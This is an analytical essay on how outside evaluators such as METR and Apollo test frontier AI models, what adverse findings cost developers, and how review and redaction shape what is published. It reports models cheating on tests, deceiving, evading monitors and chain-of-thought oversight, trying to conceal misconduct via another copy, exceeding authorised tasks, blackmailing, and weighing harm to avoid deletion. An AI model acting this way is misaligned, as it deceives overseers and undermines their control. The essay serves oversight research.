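The standard method also gives the result least flattering to OpenAI, a time horizon of 11.3 hours for Sol. Transformer noted that this put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The Decoder gave Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours. That figure falls within Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours, so the comparison doesn't establish which model was more capable. But it does show that cheating can harm a developer both by making its model look untrustworthy and by lowering the model's score relative to a competitor's.

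METR has had trouble measuring other models too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure even as they improved.

### Why METR found some of this reassuring

OpenAI had found troubling behaviour in Sol and told METR about it. In some incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. OpenAI also reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions.

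METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported them. It inferred that OpenAI would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as a model systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developers' aims. METR credited OpenAI with closely monitoring its internal use of the model and sharing the incidents. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to penalise models for what they write in their private reasoning, or chain of thought. A model that is penalised for admitting its intentions there may learn to stop admitting them.

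METR had made a related argument about o3 a year earlier. If a developer trains a model to avoid cheating that a monitor catches, the model may learn to cheat less, but it may also learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. OpenAI's own research had found cases of this evasion. METR wrote in 2025 that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, it would have to check more carefully to be sure developers had solved the problem. It preferred that developers fix the flaw in the scoring rather than punish the model.

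METR likewise said it might become more worried if Sol's successors showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

The inference from overt faults to hidden ones is the weakest part of the argument. A monitoring system that catches conspicuous misconduct may still miss a model that takes care to hide its aims. METR acknowledged that evasion was plausible in Sol's case, because it had seen the model reason about the test environment, show substantial awareness of its situation and, in some incidents, attempt concealment. It also said that outsiders can't settle the question with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

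Testing may not expose careless developers, because a developer that wants a clean report can train away the behavior testers are likely to notice. That would lower p, the chance of an adverse finding, and could leave the model more dangerous than one that cheats openly. A developer that follows METR's advice and avoids training the chain of thought keeps its model's faults easier to find, both for itself and for outside testers.

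### Claude Opus 5.5 and later tests

METR's September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5 does not add a fourth case of cheating or deception. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and gave it five tasks, including a constrained version of a popular contest in AI research and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. It wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stated that, in the summary, it did not try to assess whether Opus 5.5 had any particular alignment properties, so the summary is not evidence that the model is honest.

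Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR as one of the outside organisations that tested the model. The next sentence reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test, and a hurried reader could miss that Anthropic ran that test itself. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says only that the results of outside testing were consistent with its own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. The card also reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when it ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products.

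METR caught both o3 and Sol cheating while measuring their ability, because it had to check how they got their scores to interpret them. But a test of ability could easily miss deception that doesn't affect the score. Apollo found deception in Opus 4 because it had built scenarios to look for it.

The scope an evaluator agrees to therefore affects p before anyone negotiates over publication. The evaluator may be the one who narrows it. METR explained in its Sol report that it had focused on ability because it considered ability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models, though it expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

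The next Anthropic model METR tested before release was Claude Mythos 5.2, under another unpaid agreement to assess AI research ability. In a summary published in November, METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

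## What happened to developers after embarrassing findings

OpenAI and Anthropic grew very fast while METR and Apollo were reporting cheating and deception in the two companies' models. The reports brought bad press, but it is hard to name a customer or an investor that either company lost because of them. Evidence on the size of the loss (L in the formula) is therefore mostly indirect, and some of it comes from other industries.

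### Press coverage

Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, about as damning a conclusion as an evaluator can reach. But Fortune opened its story with the blackmail test, which Anthropic had run itself, and then reported that Anthropic's new models had beaten OpenAI's latest on a software engineering benchmark. It mentioned Apollo's advice only after that. Anthropic would probably have faced much of the embarrassment even without Apollo.

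Coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on the outside finding, at least in the specialist press. But bad coverage costs a developer money only if customers, investors or officials act on it.

### Customers and revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of that year. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in 2025. Its revenue grew twelvefold that year, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026).

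OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered much from METR's report on Sol either. METR published it at the end of June 2026, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the following quarter. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which is slow only by its own standards. Mowshowitz blamed the products, saying that users disliked several versions of Opus, that Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

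The findings may still have reduced the companies' sales. To measure the loss, we would need to know what the companies would have sold if the evaluators had reported nothing bad. If an embarrassing finding had cost Anthropic 2% of its sales in that quarter, it would have lost about $340 million, but its revenue would have grown by 45% instead of 48%, and nobody could have detected the loss from the accounts.

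A company can also lose customers to bad headlines and still grow for other reasons. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to an early focus on business customers. Some programmers will leave a model because they themselves have caught it cheating, not because of anything METR wrote.

Other things were happening to both companies at the same time. METR published its first results on o3 in April 2025. That same month, according to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, and an update to GPT-4o made the model agree with almost anything users told it. People who thought less of OpenAI that spring may therefore have had reasons other than METR's results.

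In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the court case ends. The company also said that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a homicide investigation in July. A customer who left Anthropic that summer might have been reacting to the dispute or the false tip, or might have preferred Astra.

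### How an event study works

Economists often estimate what a piece of news costs a company with an event study, which uses the share price. The analyst first looks at a period of normal trading, often several months or a year, and works out how the shares usually move with the market. This gives a prediction for the day of the news, and the difference between the actual return and the prediction is called the abnormal return:

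abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the shares' usual drift and b is their usual sensitivity to the market. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a 1% rise in the market predicts a 1.5% rise in the shares. If the shares fall by 2% instead, the abnormal return is −3.5%. Analysts often add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to react.

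One event rarely proves much, because share prices move for many reasons. Tangermann put Anthropic's market value at over $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading. If, for illustration, its shares typically stray 3% from the prediction on an ordinary day, an analyst would need to see an abnormal return of about 6%, or nearly $80 billion, to be reasonably sure that it wasn't chance. A loss of $1 billion would be far too small to detect. Researchers therefore average over many events at many companies, so that unrelated movements mostly cancel out.

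The method needs a share price, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when the findings on o3, Opus 4 and Sol came out. A private company's shares get a new price only when it raises money or existing shareholders sell, which may happen months apart, and that price reflects everything that has happened since the last one. Google and Meta are listed, but their share prices also reflect large businesses besides AI. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, prediction markets gave a rough substitute, and Mowshowitz inferred from them that the company's value fell by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue.

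Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Analysts can now study its share price, but a few weeks of trading in unusual conditions can't establish how the shares normally behave. The shares were sold at $83, rose above $111 and fell back within minutes. They closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal the week before, and candidates who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress.

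On November 30, in its first big safety announcement after the listing, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident had prompted the delay. The shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have been reacting to something else that day. The delay was also voluntary, so the jump is weak evidence of how they would react to a bad report from METR.

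The consultancy Brattle describes a further problem with AI companies in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026). News about one AI company can move the shares of others, and sometimes the whole market. If a report of deception in one model made investors doubt the entire industry, the market index would fall too. The event study would then subtract part of the damage as if it were an unrelated market decline.

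### What other bad news has cost

Data breaches are the best-studied comparison, and the evidence on them conflicts. A study of 776 cyber-attacks on American listed companies between 2012 and 2022 found an average loss of $309 million in market value on the day the attack was reported. Share prices moved more when influential outlets carried the news. That suggests a finding in a major newspaper would do more harm than the same finding on an evaluator's website, though worse breaches also attract more coverage.

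*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, also used data from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant abnormal returns across the market. The paper corrected for two problems that can make chance look like an effect. Share prices often become more volatile around an event, so returns shouldn't be judged against the normal level of noise. Events close together may also share a common shock, so a hundred incidents don't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Earlier studies had mostly found losses, and these corrections give a good reason to doubt at least some of those findings.

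There is less research on failures of AI itself. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) puts the average short-term loss at 21% of share value, but the sample was five American firms, so one or two large losses could account for most of that average. The spillover to the rest of the financial industry was 0.13% over three days. A larger event study of 120 AI service failures also found that they reduced the value of the companies involved. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones.

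Most of these incidents had victims. A company that loses its customers' data faces lawsuits, repairs and refunds as well as embarrassment, while METR's discovery that Sol cheats on software tests harmed nobody directly. So the immediate loss from an adverse finding is probably smaller than from a breach that gets similar attention, unless the finding makes customers or officials doubt that the developer can control its models at all.

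### The subpoenas of 2026

At the end of September 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not previously known about. Two weeks later, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

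Curi (2026) first reported, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's account of that report, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic thought the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

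This is a real regulatory consequence, but the reporting links it to incidents, not to METR's or Apollo's test results. On this evidence, it shouldn't count as a downside of inviting evaluators.

Adverse findings could still become relevant later. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. A developer would look worse in that comparison if it had kept a test result quiet than if it had published the result in its system card. According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If these organisations include evaluators, the agency could probably obtain findings that an NDA has kept from the public.

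### Releases, and the model OpenAI shelved

The three outside findings didn't keep any of the models off the market. OpenAI released o3 and Sol. Anthropic changed its training after Apollo's warning and then released Opus 4. It launched Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, a concern separate from Apollo's.

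The most visible setback followed OpenAI's own safety tests. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

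Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that people had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI gave up that improvement, at least for a while, but it still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, so it may have lost little more than a month's lead.

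These cases are too different to show that developers act on their own tests and ignore everyone else's. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse than o3 or Sol, and METR and Apollo had not judged either of those two models likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers may also have held back models because of outside findings that stayed confidential.

OpenAI still got a bad headline. Gangwar led with a model that lied, cheated and used apps without permission, even though the model was not for sale. However, cancelling a launch over safety is a credible sign of care because the developer has to give something up.

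### Do candid developers get punished?

Some people think a developer that publishes its models' faults suffers for it, while rivals that stay silent do not. Others think candour earns trust. People expressed both views in response to the Claude Opus 4 system card.

Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* quotes David Manheim, who asked readers to imagine that only one car company publicly counted the people its cars killed or injured. That company would look far more dangerous than its competitors, but it would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number.

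Anthropic faced outrage over the finding that Claude Opus 4 could try to alert the authorities if a tester gave it the right tools, told it to take initiative and made it believe it was helping with a serious crime. Users quickly got OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-mini to do the same. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that o3 would also resort to blackmail, with far less provocation than Opus 4 needed, and that many of the angriest critics had seen the results out of context.

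However, a few people's informal trials can't show that the rival models misbehaved as often. Apollo's comparison with other models suggests that some of the difference was real, at least for the early Opus 4.

Developers also faced criticism for not publishing. Fortune pointed out that Anthropic had released a full safety report at launch, while Google and OpenAI had recently been criticised for late or missing model cards. Lovely criticised Google for the same thing, and Anthropic for dropping an old promise to define its next level of safeguards before releasing a model this risky. A reader who commented on Lovely's post liked the system card but found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version. Anthropic had opened itself to that complaint by publishing Apollo's advice, but the same reader thought companies that admitted no risks at all were far worse.

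Praise like this came from people who read system cards, who are a small part of the market. They may matter more for recruitment than for sales. The State of AI, a commentary site, describes an employee who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, and argues that talking about existential risk has been an easy way for the company to stand out from its competitors. But warning that AI in general is dangerous hurts a developer much less than admitting that its own new model lies, so credit for the warning doesn't show that developers benefit from the admission. The goodwill also doesn't last by itself. By November 2026, Nolan found Anthropic facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

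Anthropic's candour seems to have brought it some bad headlines, but there is no sign that it lost much business as a result. It kept inviting METR back after METR criticised its risk report, but only to assess its models' ability to do AI research, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would welcome another report like Apollo's.

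## Review before publication and what it can remove

OpenAI had the right to read METR's findings on Sol before publication, and it allowed them to be published. "Review" can mean several different powers, some of which leave the evaluator with much less control than others.

### Four powers

The mildest form of review lets the developer see a draft before publication. The developer can prepare a reply, but the evaluator still decides what to publish. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had this kind of review for the public version, which they saw a week ahead.

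A developer with the power to correct errors can propose changes, and the evaluator decides which to accept. Evaluators have good reason to want such corrections. In November 2025, while METR was testing OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. The warning came one day after OpenAI told METR which version was final. METR would have struggled to discover the bug from outside. METR had no draft to share yet, but a developer reading a draft can catch the same kind of mistake. However, a developer could also falsely blame a bug for a result it disliked, and the evaluator might not be able to tell.

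A developer that can remove confidential information makes the final decision on whether particular facts are published, while the evaluator still controls the conclusions. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report could remove their own non-public facts.

A developer with the power to block publication can stop a whole report or a conclusion in it. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had no right to disclose findings outside the labs in its first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* nevertheless lists a March 2023 report on both models, so an evaluator with no right to publish may still get permission.

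A contract that requires the developer's written approval for publication gives the developer all four powers. The developer can withhold approval until the evaluator makes any change it asks for.

### METR's notes on independence

METR's reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) each include a "note on independence". The November and June notes are almost identical. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for both reports, and a footnote in each describes how the review worked.

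On paper, OpenAI had power over the entire text and could block any of it. The communications team is a slightly odd choice to check for trade secrets, since it usually deals with the company's image, though it may have been included to coordinate announcements.

In a footnote to the Sol report, METR describes an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would only remove confidential information, not approve conclusions about safety or risk. If the limit was only informal, OpenAI could probably have insisted on more than that without breaking the contract. METR could have argued, or declined to test the next model, but the NDA might have prevented it from telling the public why. METR had described the same understanding in November, and it was still informal seven months later.

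METR then states that it made no changes to "conclusions, takeaways or tone" because of the review, nor any other changes it considered problematic. This is a broad denial, and METR is in the best position to know. It still allows for changes that METR thought harmless, and readers have to trust its judgement about those. It also covers only changes made in response to the review, so it would still be true if METR had left something out of the draft because it expected an objection.

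OpenAI had a legal right to block risk conclusions based on non-public information. That right would have covered METR's view that OpenAI would probably catch worse misbehaviour, because the view rested partly on incidents OpenAI had shared with METR. OpenAI would have found it harder to suppress the findings about cheating for long, at least where METR could demonstrate the cheating with the public model, because METR was free to publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public.

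The November footnote worded that last point slightly differently. It exempted the parts of the evaluation that depended only on *access* that was now public. Read literally, the June wording is broader, because it would also exempt a fact that OpenAI had told METR in confidence and later published itself, though METR may just have been tidying the sentence.

METR accepted these terms because it wanted to try out third-party evaluation without "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship".

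OpenAI approved all of this, including the warning about its own veto and the finding about Sol's record rate of cheating. A company using review to protect its image would probably have tried to remove both. The approval is decent evidence that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding on Sol, but poor evidence about how often it blocks material, because a report it had blocked completely would have no published note.

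### What METR removed from the GPT-5 report

Lucas Sato of METR answered a question about the GPT-5 redactions on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed further details and specific language about an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on August 1, six days before the final report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

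The checklist is a set of questions about things METR can't establish by testing, such as whether a model's training gave it a reason to hide information. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. The report describes a second improvement, in which another AI system read GPT-5's reasoning. This helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating.

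METR presented the checklist and the reading of GPT-5's reasoning as its advances in method, so the redactions removed some of the evidence that set the GPT-5 evaluation apart from earlier ones. Readers could see METR's conclusions but had less evidence to check them against.

The exact wording of an assurance can matter a lot. Suppose a developer assures an evaluator that it did not train a model to conceal its reasoning. An outsider would want to know whether that covers accidental as well as deliberate training, and whether it covers every stage of training. If someone later discovered such training, a loose summary of the assurance would make it hard to tell whether the discovery contradicted it.

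METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max summarized OpenAI's assurances in a table. OpenAI stated, for example, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results and that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR called the summary accurate but said OpenAI had given it some further details, so the redaction kept readers from seeing the full assurances. METR had not verified the statements and assumed for the assessment that they were true.

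OpenAI has a commercial reason to cut long extracts of reasoning, since competitors might learn from them how it trains its models. Such extracts are also likely to include a model's most unflattering reasoning. In November OpenAI let METR print some short ones, including one that a reviewer worried about headlines would have had an obvious reason to cut. It comes from an invented scenario in which an executive who is about to delete the model is in mortal danger, and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max never cancelled the call in ten runs, but in the printed extract it considers whether the deletion might stop if the executive were incapacitated.

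### Why deeper access widens the veto

Invited testers who have read a model's private reasoning, the developer's incident reports and the developer's answers about training will use this material in many of their conclusions. Under the terms METR describes, the developer can then block publication of those conclusions. A single confidential fact may be enough to block a conclusion, even if the rest of the evidence is public.

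A forecast in METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how this could happen. To set an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, METR extended the past growth in their time horizons. It started the projection 60 days before the release because OpenAI might already have been using equally capable models internally. The worst case was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a cautious ceiling.

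METR had chosen the 60-day ceiling before OpenAI told it anything about the subject. OpenAI later shared confidential information that allowed METR to be more confident, and METR concluded that the ceiling was justified. The entry for this assumption in the published table contains only a statement that OpenAI had shared confidential information related to it.

Suppose instead that OpenAI's head start had been four months longer than METR assumed. If time horizons double every four months, one of the growth rates METR discusses, the worst case would have risen to almost 27 hours, and METR would have had to raise its ceiling. A competitor could then have compared the new ceiling with the old method and estimated how far ahead OpenAI was. OpenAI could therefore have objected purely on grounds of confidentiality, as the informal understanding allowed, and still have removed an adverse conclusion.

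A promise to review only for confidentiality protects adverse findings less than it appears to, because an alarming conclusion is more likely to reveal the secret behind it. A competitor learns little from a reassuring conclusion, such as METR's statement that its assumptions were reasonable, because it confirms what people already expected. A confidentiality review could therefore remove alarming findings and leave reassuring ones, although there is no sign that this happened.

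In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argued that the company's pilot did not meet that pledge. Evaluators with that access would learn most of what they knew in confidence. If they worked under the same terms as METR did on Sol, OpenAI could legally block publication of almost any conclusion they reached about risk.

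The Frontier Risk Report showed that the contract doesn't have to work that way. But the companies could still withhold individual facts, so METR may have had to argue some points in the report without using all the evidence it had.

### Redaction summary statements

A newer practice is to publish a statement that gives readers some idea of what a developer has removed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They write in a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the post that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

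OpenAI agreed at the outset that the three investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was non-public. When it did, the investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the gap. If OpenAI had removed something important and they could not agree on how to describe it, that would have had to be disclosed in the summary statement.

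Suppose investigators find that a monitoring system missed 40% of incidents, and the developer considers the figure confidential. The report could say that the developer had redacted the share of incidents the system missed. Readers would know what was missing and could press the developer about it. If the developer rejected that sentence too, the investigators would have to state at the top of the report that something important had been removed. Readers might then imagine a figure worse than 40%, like Grossman's buyer faced with an unlabeled box. The developer therefore has a reason to accept the more informative description.

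A reader can infer from a clean statement that the investigators know of no important redaction that the text leaves unmentioned. OpenAI may still have removed details that the investigators thought unimportant. The statement also covers only information that mattered to their conclusions, so the developer could remove an embarrassing fact that had no bearing on their questions without making the statement false.

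The statement does not cover wording either. Wijk and colleagues disclosed separately that OpenAI had given them feedback beyond redactions, and that they had edited the post's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They chose to make those edits, and some may have improved the post. By contrast, METR said it had not changed the tone of its Sol report after OpenAI's review. A clean redaction statement therefore doesn't show that the developer influenced a report less than one without such a statement.

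A report without redactions can still rely on evidence that readers cannot see, because the developer may have left sensitive material out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the report under review, but that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

Someone who has seen both versions of a document can help readers judge what was removed. METR (2025) read an Anthropic risk report with and without its redactions and publicly judged the redactions justified on balance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a later case in which Anthropic publicly claimed that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In both cases METR was checking what Anthropic had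 chosen to make public, but readers still had to rely on METR's word.

A redaction statement is only useful if the developer can't edit or remove it. It also works better once readers expect one, and few people now would notice if a report came out without it.

### Arguments for and against review

The argument for review is strongest where an evaluator could give away a secret without realising it. METR warns its staff that they can reveal information by confirming that they lack access to something, because listeners can then narrow down the possibilities. Even the title of a calendar event can leak information if it appears on a meeting room's display. A developer is more likely than an outsider to recognise that a harmless-looking number would help a competitor.

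Security is another good reason for review, because a detailed account of how a model got past its monitoring could help someone attack a similar system before the developer has repaired it. Review can also prevent false findings, which hurt the developer unfairly and make people trust the evaluator less. Without any protection for their secrets, developers would probably share less, and evaluators would have to rely more on what they could learn as customers. METR itself values developers being able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence.

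But METR's confidentiality rules also leave staff few ways around a review. Staff may comment on a developer using only public information. Outside official communication, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they also mean that a researcher who learns something worrying under an NDA can't hint at it in an interview. The official report, which the developer reviews first, may be the only way to tell the public.

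Critics can also object that a veto may shape a report even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator that expects an objection can leave out a claim, make it vague, or base it on weaker public evidence so that the developer has no right to block it. METR's report on Sol was blunt, which is some evidence that METR doesn't routinely do this. But a blunt report can't show what else an evaluator considered writing. Earlier drafts might, but those are usually confidential too.

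Deadlines could add to the pressure. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report on November 14 and published it on November 19. With only five days to settle any disagreement, an evaluator might cut a paragraph it could have defended with more time. METR says it made no such concession on conclusions or tone. Its finding was reassuring, so the Codex-Max review was an easier test of OpenAI's restraint than the Sol review.

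### How much each power lowers the chance of publication

Letting the developer correct errors in a draft should mainly reduce the number of false findings. Seeing the draft does not by itself lower *d*, the chance that an adverse finding reaches the public in recognisable form. Review can lower *d* for true findings, but only as far as the evaluator agrees to change the emphasis.

The effect of removing confidential information depends on the finding. If a model cheats on an evaluator's own tasks, the evaluator can leave out the developer's secrets and the finding remains clear. If the finding is itself confidential, such as a run of serious incidents inside the company, redaction may leave only a vague remark that few people understand. With a redaction summary statement, readers at least learn that something important is missing, though not what it is.

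For the power to block, a rough formula is enough:

d = 1 − s × v

Here s is the share of adverse findings that depend on non-public information, and v is the chance that the developer blocks such a finding. The formula assumes that all other adverse findings are published. In the earlier example, a careless developer avoids outside testing when d is above 0.5. If s is 0.4, d can't fall below 0.6 even if the developer blocks everything it can, so the careless developer still avoids testing. If deeper access raises s to 0.8, the careless developer breaks even by blocking five out of eight findings that depend on non-public information. Deeper access also helps testers find more, so a developer that never used its veto would probably see more adverse findings published.

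The published evidence suggests that v is close to zero, since METR says OpenAI's review changed no conclusions in METR's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or Sol. With s at 0.8 and v at 0.1, d would be 0.92, which is too high for a careless developer to count on unflattering findings staying unpublished.

The average may be misleading, however, because a developer has good reason to save its veto for the worst findings. If it blocks a report, the evaluator might refuse to work with it again, and news of the veto might leak and look worse than the original finding. Those risks probably outweigh the benefit of blocking an embarrassment on the scale of Sol's cheating, but a finding that threatened a launch or a large government contract could be worth blocking anyway. If so, the veto would reduce the developer's expected loss by more than its rare use suggests, because the few findings it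 stopped would be the ones with the largest L.

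## Framing and the document that carries the finding

Even when a developer leaves a finding intact, it may be able to choose where readers first see it and what text surrounds it. Outside findings on frontier models usually come out in one of three kinds of document. The developer can describe the finding in its system card, where it writes all the surrounding text. The evaluator can publish its own report, which the developer has no part in writing. The evaluator can also review a risk report, a document in which a developer argues that the risk from its models is low. In a review, the evaluator comments last, but on an argument that the developer wrote.

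METR's results on o3 show how much the choice of document can matter. OpenAI's system card gave an average of about 1% for reward hacking, while METR's own account gave 30% for one collection of tasks. A customer who read only the system card had no reason to expect the higher figure.

### Apollo's words in Anthropic's system card

Anthropic quoted Apollo's summary of the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot at length, as eight bullet points, with the advice against deploying the model at the end. By quoting Apollo instead of paraphrasing, Anthropic gave up its most powerful way to frame the findings. If it had written only that an outside group found elevated rates of deception in an early version, few readers would have guessed that the group had advised against release.

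Anthropic kept control of the text around the summary of Apollo's findings, which starts 30 pages into a card of about 120. Just before the summary, Anthropic describes some bad behaviour in an extreme invented scenario and says it is not acutely concerned. Just after it, Anthropic objects to the tests and offers reassurance about the final model. Someone reading the card in order therefore sees Apollo's warning between two reassurances, although in the second Anthropic also concedes that the increase in such behaviour was highly concerning.

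One bracketed phrase may have helped Anthropic more than any of this. The subject of six of Apollo's eight points is "[the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot]", in the square brackets editors use when they replace someone's original wording. Anyone who quoted one of those sentences in full had to repeat that the snapshot was early. TechCrunch did so when it quoted the advice against deployment, and it also included the qualification in its headline, *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude*.

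### Which qualifications the press kept

Axios and Fortune both wrote about the card at launch. The table compares their articles with what Anthropic and Apollo had written in it.

| Qualification in the system card | Whom it helps | Axios | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo tested an early version | Anthropic | Kept in the text, missing from the headline | Kept |
| The snapshot's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed | Anthropic | Cut from the end of a quotation | Left out |
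| The snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming | Anthropic | Left out | Left out |
| Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" | Anthropic | Left out | Left out |
| Anthropic had changed the model's training since | Anthropic | Mentioned as "safety fixes" | Kept, but attached to another fault |
| A missing dataset was only part of the cause | Critics | Left out | Left out |
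| Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model | Critics | Left out | Left out |

The cut in the second row is the clearest case of failed framing. Axios quoted Apollo on the self-spreading worms, the forged legal documents and the hidden notes, but ended the quotation just before Apollo added that probably none of it would have worked. The quoted sentence is also one of the two places that refer only to "the model", without the brackets. Axios had mentioned the early version one sentence earlier, so a careful reader could still work out which model had tried to write worms. But anyone who saw only the headline learned that Anthropic's "new AI model" could deceive and blackmail.

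The test that Fortune called "highly contrived" was Anthropic's own blackmail scenario. Fortune also reported that Anthropic had largely fixed the early versions' willingness to follow dangerous instructions by restoring a dataset. In the card, Anthropic attributes most of the deception Apollo saw to this same obedience. Fortune didn't make that connection, so its readers couldn't tell that the fix was related to Apollo's warning.

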